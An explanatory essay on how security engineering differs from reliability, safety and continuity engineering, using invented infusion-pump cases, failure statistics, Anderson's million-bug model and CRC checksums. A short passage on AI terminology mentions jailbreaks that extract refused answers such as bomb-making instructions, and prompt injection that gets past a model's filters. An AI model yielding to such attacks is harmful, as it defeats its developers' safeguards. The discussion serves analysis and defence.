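# How security differs from safety and reliability engineering

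## What reliability, safety, continuity and security each mean

Security engineering protects a system against people who want to make it fail or to get something from it that they have no right to. Specialists in three related fields worry about many of the same failures but mostly plan for unintentional causes. Reliability engineers try to keep a system working, safety engineers try to keep it from hurting anyone, and continuity planners try to keep an organisation going when something it depends on stops working.

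Security and dependability, an umbrella term for reliability, safety and related properties, developed as separate fields. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes how the two research communities began to converge. Dependability researchers realised that by leaving out malice they had been working on only part of the problem, and security researchers realised that they had focused too much on secrecy. In industries such as energy and transport, safety and security came together later and more abruptly. *The Coupling of Safety and Security* (Bieder and Pettersen Gould, 2020) dates this change to the attacks of 11 September 2001, before which security was a small part of the work of managers and regulators in those industries. Many organisations are still unsure whether to handle safety and security in one department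 or two.

### One pump, four properties

A hospital infusion pump illustrates how reliability, safety, continuity and security differ. It pushes a drug from a bag or syringe into a patient's vein at a rate a nurse sets. A modern pump has a small computer, an alarm and a network connection. The cases that follow are invented.

Reliability is the continuity of correct service. Jonsson and Olovsson, in *Security in a Dependability Perspective*, treat it as the probability that a system delivers its service under specified conditions for a stated time. In symbols, R(t) = P(T > t), where T is the time to the first failure. Availability is the probability that the system is ready at a given instant. A pump that halts once a week and restarts within a minute is available 99.99% of the time, yet a doctor could not count on it for an uninterrupted seven-day infusion. If this pump detects each stall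 and sounds its alarm, and the patient is only getting fluids and can do without them for a minute, then the pump is unreliable but safety, continuity and security all hold.

Avižienis and colleagues define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. Other definitions allow for degrees. Zhao (2026) reports in *Not All Anquan Is the Same* that ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, where risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. For example, a nurse who means to enter 10 millilitres an hour might enter 100 on a pump built without an upper limit for that drug. If the pump delivers exactly 100 and the patient is hurt, safety has failed, but whether reliability has also failed depends on the definition of failure. Jonsson and Olovsson measure failure against the system's specification, which the pump met. Avižienis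 and colleagues also count it as a failure when the specification described the needed function badly, so by their definition the pump did not give correct service, because it lacked a dose limit.

Avižienis and colleagues define security as a composite of confidentiality (no unauthorised disclosure of information), integrity (no unauthorised alteration of the system) and availability for authorised actions only. The pump should therefore be ready for the nurse but unusable by a visitor with a laptop. If an outsider uses an unchanged factory password to read patients' treatment records in the pump's log, security has failed even though every dose still arrives correct and on time.

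Continuity is an organisation's ability to keep delivering its products or services during a disruption, or to resume them soon. It therefore describes the hospital more than the pump. If a burst pipe floods the room where an outpatient clinic gives infusions, and staff postpone a week of appointments, the clinic has lost continuity. It has not had a failure of reliability, safety or security, because the pumps work, the patients can wait without harm and nobody broke in.

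The four terms overlap, most obviously at availability, which reliability engineers and security engineers both claim. Jonsson and Olovsson found this awkward and proposed new definitions. They divide everyone who might receive something from a system into authorised users and non-users. Reliability and availability then describe the service that users get, and confidentiality describes how well the system refuses service to non-users. Security is reduced to preventing people from deliberately introducing faults or weaknesses. The advantage is that an engineer could use the same methods to handle a failure from a break-in and a failure from a burnt-out component. Avižienis and colleagues still kept the three-part definition of security, which is the one most readers will meet.

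### From fault to failure

Reliability engineers talk about faults and security engineers talk about attacks, but Avižienis and colleagues describe both with one causal chain. A fault can cause an error, which is a wrong internal state, and the error causes a failure if it affects the service that users receive. Suppose radiation flips one bit in the pump's memory and changes the stored rate from 10 to 42. The flip is the fault, the wrong rate is the error, and the failure occurs when the pump runs at 42. Many errors never cause a failure. For example, the nurse may overwrite the bad value by entering a new rate before the infusion starts. A fault that has not yet produced an error is dormant, and an error that nobody has detected is latent.

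The chain repeats from level to level. A memory chip's failure is a fault in the pump, and the pump's failure is a fault in the ward's treatment. An attack is a malicious fault from outside the system, and it enters the same chain.

The paper classifies faults from eight viewpoints, such as whether they arise in development or in use, inside or outside the system, in hardware or in software. Each viewpoint is a two-way distinction, which would give 256 combinations, and the paper lists 31 of them as likely. Three of the viewpoints (objective, intent and capability) apply only to people, who tend to confuse them in everyday talk about accidents and attacks.

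A malicious fault is one that somebody introduces to do harm, whether by stopping the service, getting at confidential information or altering the system. A developer with a grudge might hide code in the pump that triples the dose on a chosen date. Insiders count as intruders when they exceed their rights. Attacks can also use physical means. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker warms a memory chip with a hairdryer until the resulting errors let software get past security protections.

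People also introduce faults deliberately but without malice. A designer might give every pump the same factory password so that nurses can get in quickly in an emergency, or a nurse might silence a repeating alarm to let a patient sleep. Both know what they are doing but make a bad trade-off because they misjudge the consequences. Often nobody recognises such a decision as a fault until after the failure. A mistake is different because the person is unaware of the act itself, as when a programmer forgets to check the length of an incoming message or a nurse presses the wrong key.

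Both bad decisions and mistakes can result from incompetence. Avižienis and colleagues made incompetence a separate class because some very harmful errors come from people who lack the professional competence for the job they took on, and classifying these errors as accidents would hide their cause. Organisations can also be incompetent in this sense. The paper's example is the Advanced Automation System, which was meant to replace ageing air traffic control systems in the United States but failed in development, wasting $1.5 billion. It may take a board of inquiry or a court to tell incompetence from bad luck in a particular case.

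A deliberate act is not necessarily malicious. The nurse who silences the alarm does so on purpose, but she is authorised to touch the pump, so hardly anyone would consider her a security problem. Definitions of security that refer only to "intentional" harm must therefore mean that someone intended the harm itself, since ordinary accidents often involve deliberate acts too.

An attack usually needs both a fault committed by the attacker and a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that lets an external fault harm the system. The vulnerability is typically a programmer's oversight, such as the unchecked message length, which Avižienis and colleagues would class as human-made, non-malicious and non-deliberate. It may sit in the code for years before somebody writes an exploit, a script that uses the oversight to get into the pump, and runs it with malicious intent. Natural events can also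 harm a system through a vulnerability. Jonsson and Olovsson give the example of an unshielded cable that picks up electrical noise, and Avižienis and colleagues liken an intrusion to a physical disturbance that gets in where shielding is missing.

A reliability engineer and a security engineer may be looking for the same bug, but they are not equally likely to learn of it. Jonsson and Olovsson distinguish an error, which spreads when the system uses the affected part in normal operation, from a vulnerability, which does nothing in normal operation and only opens a channel for faults from outside. A hospital could run a vulnerable pump for ten years and find no trace of the weakness in its maintenance records. The two-fault pattern has exceptions, since developers sometimes plant a vulnerability on purpose, and some attackers break in once to create a weakness they can use later. These terms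 add little when the attack is simple physical damage, such as smashing the pump's screen with a hammer.

### Random and systematic faults

It is tempting to say that reliability engineering covers random faults and security engineering covers chosen ones. The half about reliability is wrong.

A random fault is one whose occurrence a stable probability can describe, as when a bearing wears out or radiation strikes a chip. A systematic fault is a flaw of design or code that causes the same failure whenever its trigger occurs. Software flaws are systematic, because code does not wear. (Programs do show something like wear. Avižienis and colleagues list memory leaks and accumulating rounding errors under the name of software ageing, and a pump that nobody restarts for a month could suffer from either. But the leak itself is a flaw that was there from the first day.)

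Reliability engineers still justifiably assign probabilities to software failures. Suppose the pump's program miscalculates the dose whenever a nurse changes the rate in the same second that the battery warning sounds. If this coincidence occurs in a fraction *p* of infusions, and infusions are independent of one another, the probability of completing *n* infusions without this failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 in 100,000 and a hospital gives 50,000 infusions a year, the chance of a year without this failure is about 61%. The program responds to the coincidence the same way every time, so all the randomness in that figure comes from the operational profile, which is the distribution of inputs the pump receives in ordinary use.

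The example resembles many real software flaws. According to Avižienis and colleagues, most of the flaws that remain in large and complex software after testing are "elusive", meaning they depend on intricate combinations of internal state and outside requests that occur rarely and are hard to reproduce. Their effects look so much like those of transient hardware faults that the paper groups the two together as intermittent faults. A probability model therefore suits many software failures, provided nobody who knows which combination triggers a failure deliberately produces it.

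### Two lines between safety and security

Many languages, including Chinese, have one word for both safety and security. Zhao, who wants Chinese engineers to adopt a separate word for security, describes a problem this can cause. A team claims that a self-driving car has a countermeasure for every hazard the team has identified. But an attacker could bypass the signature check on software updates and install one that changes what the car's sensors react to. This security threat defeats the team's safety claim. Reviewers whose documents use the same word for both may ask only whether the list of hazards is complete, and never ask for evidence about the signature check.

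English has separate words for safety and security but uses them to make two different distinctions, both of which Bieder and Pettersen Gould find in the academic literature. One is based on intent, so that safety concerns accidents and security concerns malice. The other is based on the direction of harm, so that safety means the system does not harm its environment and security means the environment does not harm the system. Zhao credits a concise version of the second distinction to the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, and acknowledges that it is not a complete definition.

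Writers often switch between these two distinctions as if they were the same. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) aims to make such hidden differences visible. The framework is named after the two distinctions, system against environment and malicious against accidental, and crosses them to form a grid. Four things that could happen to the infusion pump fill the grid's main squares.

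| What happens | Cause | What is harmed | Line drawn by intent | Line drawn by direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worn valve lets too much drug through | Accident | The patient | Safety | Safety |
| An intruder copies the pump's records | Malice | The hospital's system | Security | Security |
| A power surge wipes the pump's list of doses | Accident | The pump | Safety | Security |
| An intruder raises the dose over the network | Malice | The patient | Security | Safety |

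The two distinctions agree on the worn valve and the copied records, which is probably why people can mix them without noticing a problem. They disagree on the power surge and the raised dose. Neither label sounds right for the power surge, and most engineers would use a word such as robustness, which Avižienis and colleagues define as dependability in the face of external faults. The raised dose matters more in practice. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) treats cases of this kind as a sequence in which a security failure leads to harm in the outside world, and that harm falls under safety. This reading seems the most useful because it makes clear that a hospital needs both kinds of engineer. Bieder and Pettersen Gould note that some authors add a further direction for harm that a system does to itself, as when the pump's charger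 overheats the pump's circuit board.

Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet mapped the definitions used in three sectors (the power grid, nuclear generation, and telecommunications and data networks) onto their grid, and found inconsistencies and overlaps. General standards do not resolve these inconsistencies. *ISO 25010*, a quality model for software, lists integrity under security and describes it as protection from unauthorised changes, whether caused by malicious action or computer error. A definition based on intent would exclude computer error from security. The standard's description of safety covers avoiding states that endanger life, health, property or the environment, and does not mention why the danger arose.

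Safety and security are separate in daily work. Bieder and Pettersen Gould observe that airport security screeners and safety staff have different training and technology and work in entirely different ways. But Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, holds that intent matters little to the analysis. Her chapter in Bieder and Pettersen Gould's book is titled *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*.

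### Continuity and its two clocks

Continuity planners need the grid less, because they start from the disruption and work forward. ISO 22301, the international standard for business continuity management, defines continuity as an organisation's capability to keep delivering its products and services during a disruption, within a time it can accept and at a level it has set beforehand. The disruption can have any cause, but ISO still groups continuity with security. Its vocabulary for this family of standards is titled *Security and resilience* (2018), an edition since withdrawn.

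Two targets make the idea measurable. The recovery time objective is how soon after a disruption an activity must be running again, at least at the agreed minimum level. The recovery point objective is the point in time before the disruption to which staff must be able to restore the data, so it sets how much recent work the organisation is prepared to lose.

Suppose a hospital has set a recovery time of four hours and a recovery point of fifteen minutes for the server that sends doctors' drug orders to the pumps. The server stops at 14:00. The last usable copy of its data dates from 13:50, and technicians have the service running again at 17:00. The hospital has lost three hours of service and ten minutes of orders, both within the limits, and nurses have worked more slowly from paper in the meantime. The targets also affect what the technicians prepare, since they must copy the data at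 least every fifteen minutes to meet the recovery point. The same two targets apply whether the cause is a flooded server room, a burnt-out disk or an extortionist who encrypts the data.

### The same words in AI

In AI, the dispute over terms has affected which agencies fund which research. Qi and colleagues point to a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems that explicitly excluded research on securing them against adversaries, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded defences against deception through its own programme. Researchers have also disagreed about where security belongs. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 paper, dealt mainly with accidents and treated security as a neighbouring field. Later authors counted security problems as part of AI safety, while some in the security community counted safety as part of AI security.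 Qi and colleagues feared that when academics call for "AI safety" rules and assume the term includes security, policymakers used to the older distinction will read it narrowly and leave security out.

Qi and colleagues' 2024 framework, now best read as a record of how the two traditions stood at the time, uses both distinctions. Direction of harm separates the objectives, and intent separates the threat models, which are the assumptions about who or what might cause trouble. They apply the framework to an argument over jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to give answers its developer trained it to refuse, in which the two sides were using different distinctions. Critics said that the bomb-making instructions people extracted this way were too naive to be of use, so there was no real hazard. From a security point of view, the system is supposed to keep refusing, so an attacker who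 gets an answer has caused a failure even if the answer is useless. Qi and colleagues concede that intent has a grey area, since ordinary users feed hostile inputs to chatbots out of curiosity or for fun, as happened to Microsoft's Tay.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two by intent. It defines AI safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. It defines AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations, preserving confidentiality, integrity and availability. A model that gives wrong medical advice to a trusting user has a safety problem. It has a security problem if someone gets past its filters with prompt injection, which is text written so that the model follows it as an instruction. The definitions separate such cases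 clearly, and they match the methods used, which are testing under odd conditions for safety and adversarial modelling for security.

Lin and colleagues' definitions work less well when a swindler asks an intact model for a persuasive letter and gets it. The harm is intended, so it falls outside their definition of safety. Nobody has attacked the model's data, algorithms or operations, so it seems to fall outside their definition of security too. They admit that misuse is hard to classify.

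The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, a survey by a large group of experts, places fraud committed with AI under safety. According to Lin and colleagues, the report's definition of safety includes preventing people from using AI "for nefarious purposes", while its definition of security is limited to resistance to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code. By contrast, Zhao recounts that on 14 February 2025 the British government announced that its AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2023, would become the AI Security Institute, with national security and criminal misuse at the centre of its mission. The new name fits the distinction based on intent, whereas Qi and colleagues had found the institute's early definitions compatible with the distinction based on direction of harm. Under the latter, fraud committed with a working model is a safety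 matter because the victim is outside the system.

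## Failure rates when someone chooses the input

Reliability engineers often summarise how a device fails in one number, the failure rate λ (lambda), the expected number of failures per hour of operation. If the rate stays constant, the reliability over *t* hours is R(t) = e^(−λt), and the mean time to failure (MTTF) is 1/λ. An infusion pump with a rate of 0.0001 per hour has an MTTF of 10,000 hours. Its chance of completing a seven-day infusion without failing is e^(−0.0168), or about 98.3%.

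Under a constant failure rate, a pump that has run for a year is as likely to get through next week as a new one. This is wrong for new devices with manufacturing defects and for old ones that are wearing out, but NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, recommends the model for the long middle part of a device's life. A device with a constant failure rate will probably fail before its MTTF, though people sometimes misread the MTTF as a life it will probably reach. In NIST's example the rate is 0.01 per hour, so the MTTF is 100 hours, and the chance that the device has already failed by then is 63.21%.

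### What a run of clean tests proves

Engineers who see no failures when testing a new product still need to estimate its failure rate. If each test fails with probability *p*, then *n* independent tests all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. At any larger *p*, all *n* tests would pass less than 5% of the time. So if an infusion pump completes 3,000 test infusions without failing, its manufacturer can claim with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 1 infusion in 1,000. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper for drug-safety specialists, drug regulators also use the rule to estimate an upper limit for the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had.

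For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) applies the general formula to systems that shut down a nuclear reactor when something goes wrong. Engineers tested the one at Sizewell B, a British power station, in 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that it would fail in no more than one emergency in 1,000.

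IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, sets conditions for such claims. The tests must be independent of one another, the testers must be able to recognise a failure, and the test inputs must match the operational profile, which is the mix of inputs in ordinary use.

The pump from the previous section miscalculates the dose in 1 infusion in 100,000, when a rate change coincides with the battery warning. A run of 3,000 realistic tests has a 97% chance of missing this flaw. The manufacturer then claims fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 infusions, which is true in ordinary use. But somebody who knows about the flaw and has network access to the pump can wait for the battery warning, change the rate in that second, and cause a wrong dose every time.

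Bishop and Povyakalo's formulas show how quickly test evidence weakens as the real mix of inputs moves away from the tested mix. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests, spread over five classes of emergency in proportion to how often each is expected. The rarest class gets six tests. If the real frequencies match, the upper bound on the failure probability is about 0.1%. If the rarest class makes up 10.2% of real emergencies instead of 0.2%, the bound rises to 4%. Bishop and Povyakalo do not discuss attackers, but an attacker who can cause emergencies could cause only that class. The six tests would then be the only relevant evidence, and they rule out only failure probabilities above 39%.

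If the engineers think any class might be up to ten percentage points more common than expected, they can restore the original bound with 300 extra tests in each class. To keep that bound against an attacker who can choose the class freely, they would need about 3,000 tests in each of the five classes. Even then, the bound covers only the average failure rate within a class, and the attacker may know a particular input that always fails.

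A program's failure bound can also change when users run parts of the code in different proportions than testers did. In *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, Bishop (2002) considers a toy program with two branches, one run in 99% of tests and the other in 1%. If users later run both branches equally often, the worst-case failure bound rises 17-fold. By the same formula, it rises 34-fold if they run only the rarely tested branch. Bishop assumes that a faulty piece of code fails in proportion to how often it runs. He admits that this is open to challenge, because the share of failure-causing values passed to the code could rise even if the number of runs stays the same. An attacker who has found such a value can raise that share to 100%.

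### Murphy's computer and Satan's computer

The usual names for this contrast, programming Satan's computer and programming Murphy's, come from the Cambridge computer scientists Ross Anderson and Roger Needham. *Programming Satan's computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) is about cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges by which machines identify users and authorise payments. A protocol may have only two to five messages and looks easy to get right, yet people kept finding bugs in well-known protocols years after publication. The bugs are hard to avoid because an opponent can alter the messages at will. The programmer is in effect working on Satan's computer, which gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment. The more common problem is programming Murphy's computer, where things go wrong without anyone intending it.

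Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, writes that a reliable program has to survive random errors and mistakes, while a secure one has to survive an intelligent adversary who keeps trying to make it fail as badly as possible. The protocol example is useful because it has only five messages. That is too few to contain thousands of hidden bugs, so the attacker's advantage there comes mostly from being able to choose the input.

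### Trying again

An attacker who does not know an input that makes the system fail can search for one. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With a 1% chance per try, 100 tries give 63%, nearly the same figure as in NIST's example, because both are close to 1 − 1/e. By the rule of three, about 3/*p* tries (here 300) give a 95% chance of success. *p* is the chance that an attempt works, and whether anyone can give a probability that somebody will make the attempt is a separate and more contested question.

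A 1% failure rate that would be tolerable for a confused user is weak protection against a script that can keep trying all night. If the system locks after three tries, the attacker's chance of success drops to about 3%.

Real attackers often do better than the formula predicts because they learn from failed attempts. Suppose the pump has a two-digit service code. A random guess is right 1% of the time, but an attacker who never repeats a wrong guess is certain to succeed within 100 tries. If the pump also reveals whether the first digit is right, 20 tries are enough.

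Attackers who retry do worse when only some targets have the weakness. If 1% of a hospital's pumps still have the factory password, an attacker who tries it on a randomly chosen pump succeeds 1% of the time, but repeating it on the same pump doesn't help. The 1% is an average over pumps that always let the attacker in and pumps that never do. Trying the password once on each of 100 randomly chosen pumps gives about a 63% chance of getting into at least one, so the attacker's chances depend on whether any pump will do. Anyone who measures the success rate of repeated attacks, including attacks on AI models, has to find out whether 1% means that each attempt has a 1% chance on any target or that 1% of targets always fail.

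### A million bugs

Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, adds a defender who looks for the same bugs as the attacker, to repair them. He supposes that a large product such as Windows 2000 has 1,000,000 bugs, each with an MTTF of 1,000,000,000 hours. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer and steal a list of informers. He has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who defends the computer, has the source code, a large staff and help from allied governments, and gets 10,000,000 hours of testing a year.

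A million bugs that each appear once in a billion hours together cause one failure every thousand hours, so Paddy can expect to find about one bug a year. Anderson's paper says that by then Brian will have found 100,000 bugs, with a 10% chance that Paddy's bug is among them. Both figures are about ten times too high. At one bug per thousand hours, Brian finds about 10,000 bugs in 10,000,000 hours, and his chance of having found any particular bug is 1 − e^(−0.01), or about 1%. The paper's figures would require 100,000,000 hours of testing.

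The correction strengthens Anderson's conclusion. He wrote that Brian will have found Paddy's bug after ten years, by which time Paddy will have nine more. With the stated inputs, Brian has less than a 10% chance of knowing the first bug by then, and he would need about 69 years for an even chance. Brian's work also does little to slow Paddy down. Repairing 10,000 of the million bugs lengthens Paddy's expected search from 1,000 hours to 1,010. When Anderson returned to the example in a later paper, he gave a defender a million hours and said only that the defender would have "very little chance" of finding the attacker's bug first, which is correct.

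The result depends on the product having so many rare bugs that two people seldom find the same one. Suppose instead that it has 1,000 bugs with an MTTF of 1,000,000 hours each. The overall failure rate is still one failure per thousand hours, so a reliability engineer measuring it on the first day could not tell the two products apart. Paddy still finds about one bug a year. But Brian's 10,000,000 hours are now ten times the MTTF of each bug, so after a year he has most likely found every bug, including Paddy's, and he wins instead.

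### Testing and repair over time

Bugs in real programs have widely varying failure rates, and testers tend to find the ones with high rates first. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, calculated an upper limit on the expected failure rate that remains after testing. A bug of rate λ survives *t* hours of testing and repair with probability e^(−λt), so its expected contribution to the later failure rate is λe^(−λt). This is small for a bug with a high rate, which has almost certainly been fixed, and for a bug with a tiny rate, which seldom causes a failure even if it remains. The contribution is largest when λ = 1/*t*, where it equals 1/(e*t*), so *N* bugs together can contribute at most *N*/(e*t*) on average.

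For a program with 100 bugs and 10,000 hours of testing, the bound is one failure per 272 hours. Testers need ten times as many hours to be sure of a rate ten times lower. Anderson reports in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that the failure rate of a large system can also be expected to fall roughly this slowly, as K/*t*, where *t* is the testing time and K depends on the initial quality of the code. Software engineers had already observed that a large system needs at least 100,000 hours of testing to reach a mean time to failure of 100,000 hours.

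Bishop and Bloomfield assume that the input distribution stays stable, that repairs are immediate and that removing one fault does not affect the others. They found the bound fairly robust to accidental departures from these assumptions. If users move between several modes of use, for example, failures rise each time a new mode starts, but the bound still holds in the long run. Slow diagnosis has a larger effect, because the bound is *d* times higher if each fault has to cause *d* failures before someone repairs it. Anderson cites a finding that IBM fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time customers reported them.

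Anderson applied the K/*t* law to the long-running argument over whether publishing a program's source code helps attackers or defenders. Suppose hiding the code makes every bug *f* times harder to find. If defenders had already tested with the code in hand, hiding it from attackers would cut the rate at which they find bugs from K/*t* to K/(*ft*). But if the defenders also work without the code, their *t* hours of testing find only as many bugs as *t*/*f* hours with it, so more bugs remain. The two effects cancel and the attackers' rate is K/*t* again, so open and closed systems are equally secure in the long run.

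He writes that the result holds if there are enough bugs for statistics to apply, the bugs are independent and identically distributed, people discover them at random, and someone fixes each one as soon as it is found. He does not claim that real systems satisfy these assumptions. The theorem is most useful as a list of assumptions to check, because any that fails may give one side an advantage.

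The assumption that flaws are repaired promptly was the most obviously false. When Anderson wrote, most network attacks used flaws that were already public and had patches available. Customers had a sensible reason to delay installing patches, since a patch can stop an important system from working.

Bugs are also correlated, so finding one can lead attackers to others. Once attackers learned about stack overflows, in which an input that is too long overwrites neighbouring memory, they could bombard many programs with unsuitable inputs and see what broke. The processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs had a good record for about twenty years, but they received little outside attention in that time. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

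Testers differ in skill and motive, too. Anderson notes that evaluators paid by the vendor often find far fewer flaws than the people who attack a product after its release. In the early 1990s Sky TV encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek*, and German students who could no longer watch it legally worked hard to break the encryption. Even without hostility, a second tester who tries different things may quickly find several bugs in a program that looked very reliable after one person's extensive testing.

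*Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2004) tested whether finding and fixing flaws makes software noticeably more secure in practice. Rescorla looked for a decline in the rate at which people found vulnerabilities in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, and found no statistically reliable trend in any of them. When he grouped vulnerabilities by the year they entered the software, the rate clearly declined only for the 1999 group. Any improvement was therefore too slow to see over several years. The result does not prove that the supply of flaws was inexhaustible, because the database often lacked version numbers and interest in a program changes over time.

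### Ways out of the trap

Anderson considers several ways around the problem in the million-bug example. The first is that perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security. Paddy then needs about 100,000 hours to find one, and Anderson suggests he could recruit 100 volunteers or trade information with other attackers. Those 100,000 hours are still only a hundredth of the time Brian spends, and Brian has found only 1% of the bugs that matter.

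Removing a whole class of bugs works much better than finding bugs one at a time, because it also removes those that nobody has found yet. If half the bugs are stack overflows and a new compiler prevents them all, Paddy's expected search doubles to 2,000 hours. Brian's 10,000,000 hours of finding individual bugs added only ten hours to Paddy's search.

Designers can also make the trusted core, the part of the system that enforces security, very small. If the core had 100 bugs of the same rarity, Paddy would need about 10,000,000 hours to find one, or 10,000 years of spare time. Defenders might also be able to examine every line of a small core instead of a sample. Anderson agreed with this reasoning but doubted that vendors of mass-market platforms would build such a small core soon, because it makes applications harder to write, and platforms succeed by attracting application developers.

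Gaynor's *The worst truism in information security* disputes the idea that a defender has to be perfect while an attacker needs only one flaw. Finding a flaw is only the start of a break-in. A sandbox, which confines a program to a small part of the machine, may force the attacker to find a second flaw and a third. Other defences make a flaw harder to exploit or make the stolen data worth less. If someone is monitoring the system, a single slip can expose the attacker, so the attacker has to be perfect. Gaynor considers defenders to be winning if a successful, undetected attack costs more than its target is worth.

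Detection limits what an attacker can gain by retrying. Suppose each try has a 1% chance of success and a 5% chance of alerting someone who shuts the attacker out for good. The chance of ever succeeding is then 1 in 6, no matter how long the attacker is willing to continue, whereas without detection it would approach certainty with enough tries.

This is a good reply to the claim that one bug means defeat, because Anderson's example leaves out everything that happens after Paddy finds his bug. The reply is weaker when the damage is quick. Paddy needs to stay unnoticed only until he has copied the list of informers, and finding him the next morning will not help the informers. The reply also depends on the 5% figure being accurate. Gaynor warns that defenders who overestimate their ability to detect attacks, or who plan for amateurs and face a state intelligence service, may wrongly conclude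 that they have done enough.

### Cheaper search and slow repair

Testing hours are scarce in Anderson's million-bug model. AI systems that can read code and try out inputs make them less scarce for attackers and defenders alike. In the model, this changes the balance between the two sides even though both have the tool.

The table shows where both sides stand after one year if they search faster by the same factor. The last two columns count the bugs that Paddy has found and can still use. In one, Brian's side immediately repairs every bug it finds. In the other, it can repair only 10,000 a year, and it chooses them without knowing which ones Paddy has.

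| Search speed | Bugs Paddy finds | Share of all bugs Brian finds | Paddy's usable bugs, immediate repair | Paddy's usable bugs, 10,000 repairs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2001 | 1 | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times faster | 10 | 9.5% | 9 | 10 |
| 100 times faster | 100 | 63% | 37 | 99 |
| 1,000 times faster | 1,000 | over 99.9% | fewer than 0.1 | 990 |

If bugs are repaired immediately, faster search helps Paddy at first but eventually hurts him, because Brian's larger effort exhausts the supply of bugs. If bugs can be repaired only at a fixed rate, Paddy gains from every increase in search speed. Anderson anticipated this bottleneck even at the original speed, joking that Brian would send so many reports that Microsoft would stop reading them. These results depend on a model that gives both sides the same tools and adds no new code during the year. But they suggest that a software company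 worried about AI-assisted attackers should work out how many confirmed flaws it can repair in a month before it buys more scanning.

Users then have to install the repairs. Rescorla compares a researcher who reports a flaw with one who keeps quiet. Reporting it leads to a patch, but also reveals the flaw to every attacker while many machines are still unpatched. Call the damage from those attacks C_pub. Keeping quiet does no harm unless an attacker rediscovers the flaw. If that happens, secret attacks cause damage C_priv before the flaw eventually becomes public and causes C_pub as well. If the probability of rediscovery is *p*, reporting lowers the expected damage from intrusions only when *p*(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

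In Anderson's example, a thousand attackers like Paddy would together do a million hours of testing a year, so the chance *p* that they find any given bug is only 0.1%. Reporting the bug would be worthwhile only if secret attacks did about a thousand times as much damage as public ones. If AI tools made those attackers a thousand times faster, *p* would rise to 63%, and reporting would be worthwhile once secret attacks did about 0.6 times as much damage as public ones. Faster search therefore weakens the case for leaving flaws alone.

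It does not reduce C_pub, which depends on how long machines stay unpatched. A hospital that updates its pumps once a year could be exposed for most of that year to a flaw the manufacturer has already announced and fixed, even one that no attacker would have found without the announcement.

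## Error checks and redundancy under attack

Testing never finds every flaw, so engineers also build in ways to handle faults while a system is running. Checksums detect altered data, and redundancy lets working units cover for a broken one. A checksum works well if the data was altered without regard to the check, and redundancy works well if the units seldom fail together, but an attacker can violate both conditions.

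### How a checksum catches noise

A checksum is a short value that a sender computes from a message and attaches to it. The receiver repeats the computation and rejects the message if the results differ. Many networks use the cyclic redundancy check (CRC), which is the remainder from a kind of long division. The sender treats the message as a binary number, appends some zeros and divides by a fixed, public number, using exclusive or (XOR) instead of subtraction. The XOR of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same.

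Suppose a hospital server sends an infusion pump a rate of 10, or 001010 in six bits, with a three-bit CRC that uses the divisor 1011. The server appends three zeros to get 001010000. It then XORs the divisor with the four bits starting at the first 1, which turns 1010 into 0001 and leaves 000001000. Doing the same at the remaining 1 turns 1000 into 0011 and leaves 000000011. The last three bits, 011, are the CRC, so the server sends 001010 011.

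If noise flips the first bit on the way, the rate becomes 101010, or 42. The CRC of 101010 is 001, which does not match the 011 that arrived, so the pump rejects the message.

In a 2015 report for the US aviation regulator, *Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms*, Koopman, Driscoll and Hall calculate how often such checks miss an error. If noise makes a message essentially random, a *k*-bit check matches by chance with probability 1/2ᵏ, whatever method produced the check. That is 1 in 8 for the three-bit example and about 1 in 4.3 billion for a 32-bit check.

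Noise usually flips only a few bits, and a good CRC detects such errors more reliably than chance would. Its Hamming distance is the smallest number of flipped bits that can escape detection, so a CRC with a Hamming distance of 4 catches every error of one, two or three bits. Koopman and colleagues assume that bit errors are random and independent, and they warn that their results may not hold if the errors have a pattern, for example because of a hardware fault partway through a network. An attacker's changes also have a pattern, so the results may not hold for them either.

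### Altering a message without the key

If the server sends the rate unencrypted, an attacker can easily forge it, because the divisor is public and anyone can write 101010, compute its CRC and send both. Lin and colleagues use this case to illustrate their distinction between safety and security. A CRC detects errors caused by noise on the line, but an intelligent adversary can recompute it.

Encryption stops an attacker from reading a message and its CRC, but it does not always stop the attacker from changing both so that the check still passes. A CRC is linear, which means that the CRC of two messages XORed together is the XOR of their CRCs. To flip the first bit of an unknown message, an attacker computes that the CRC of the change, 100000, is 010, then XORs 100000 onto the encrypted message and 010 onto the encrypted CRC as they pass.

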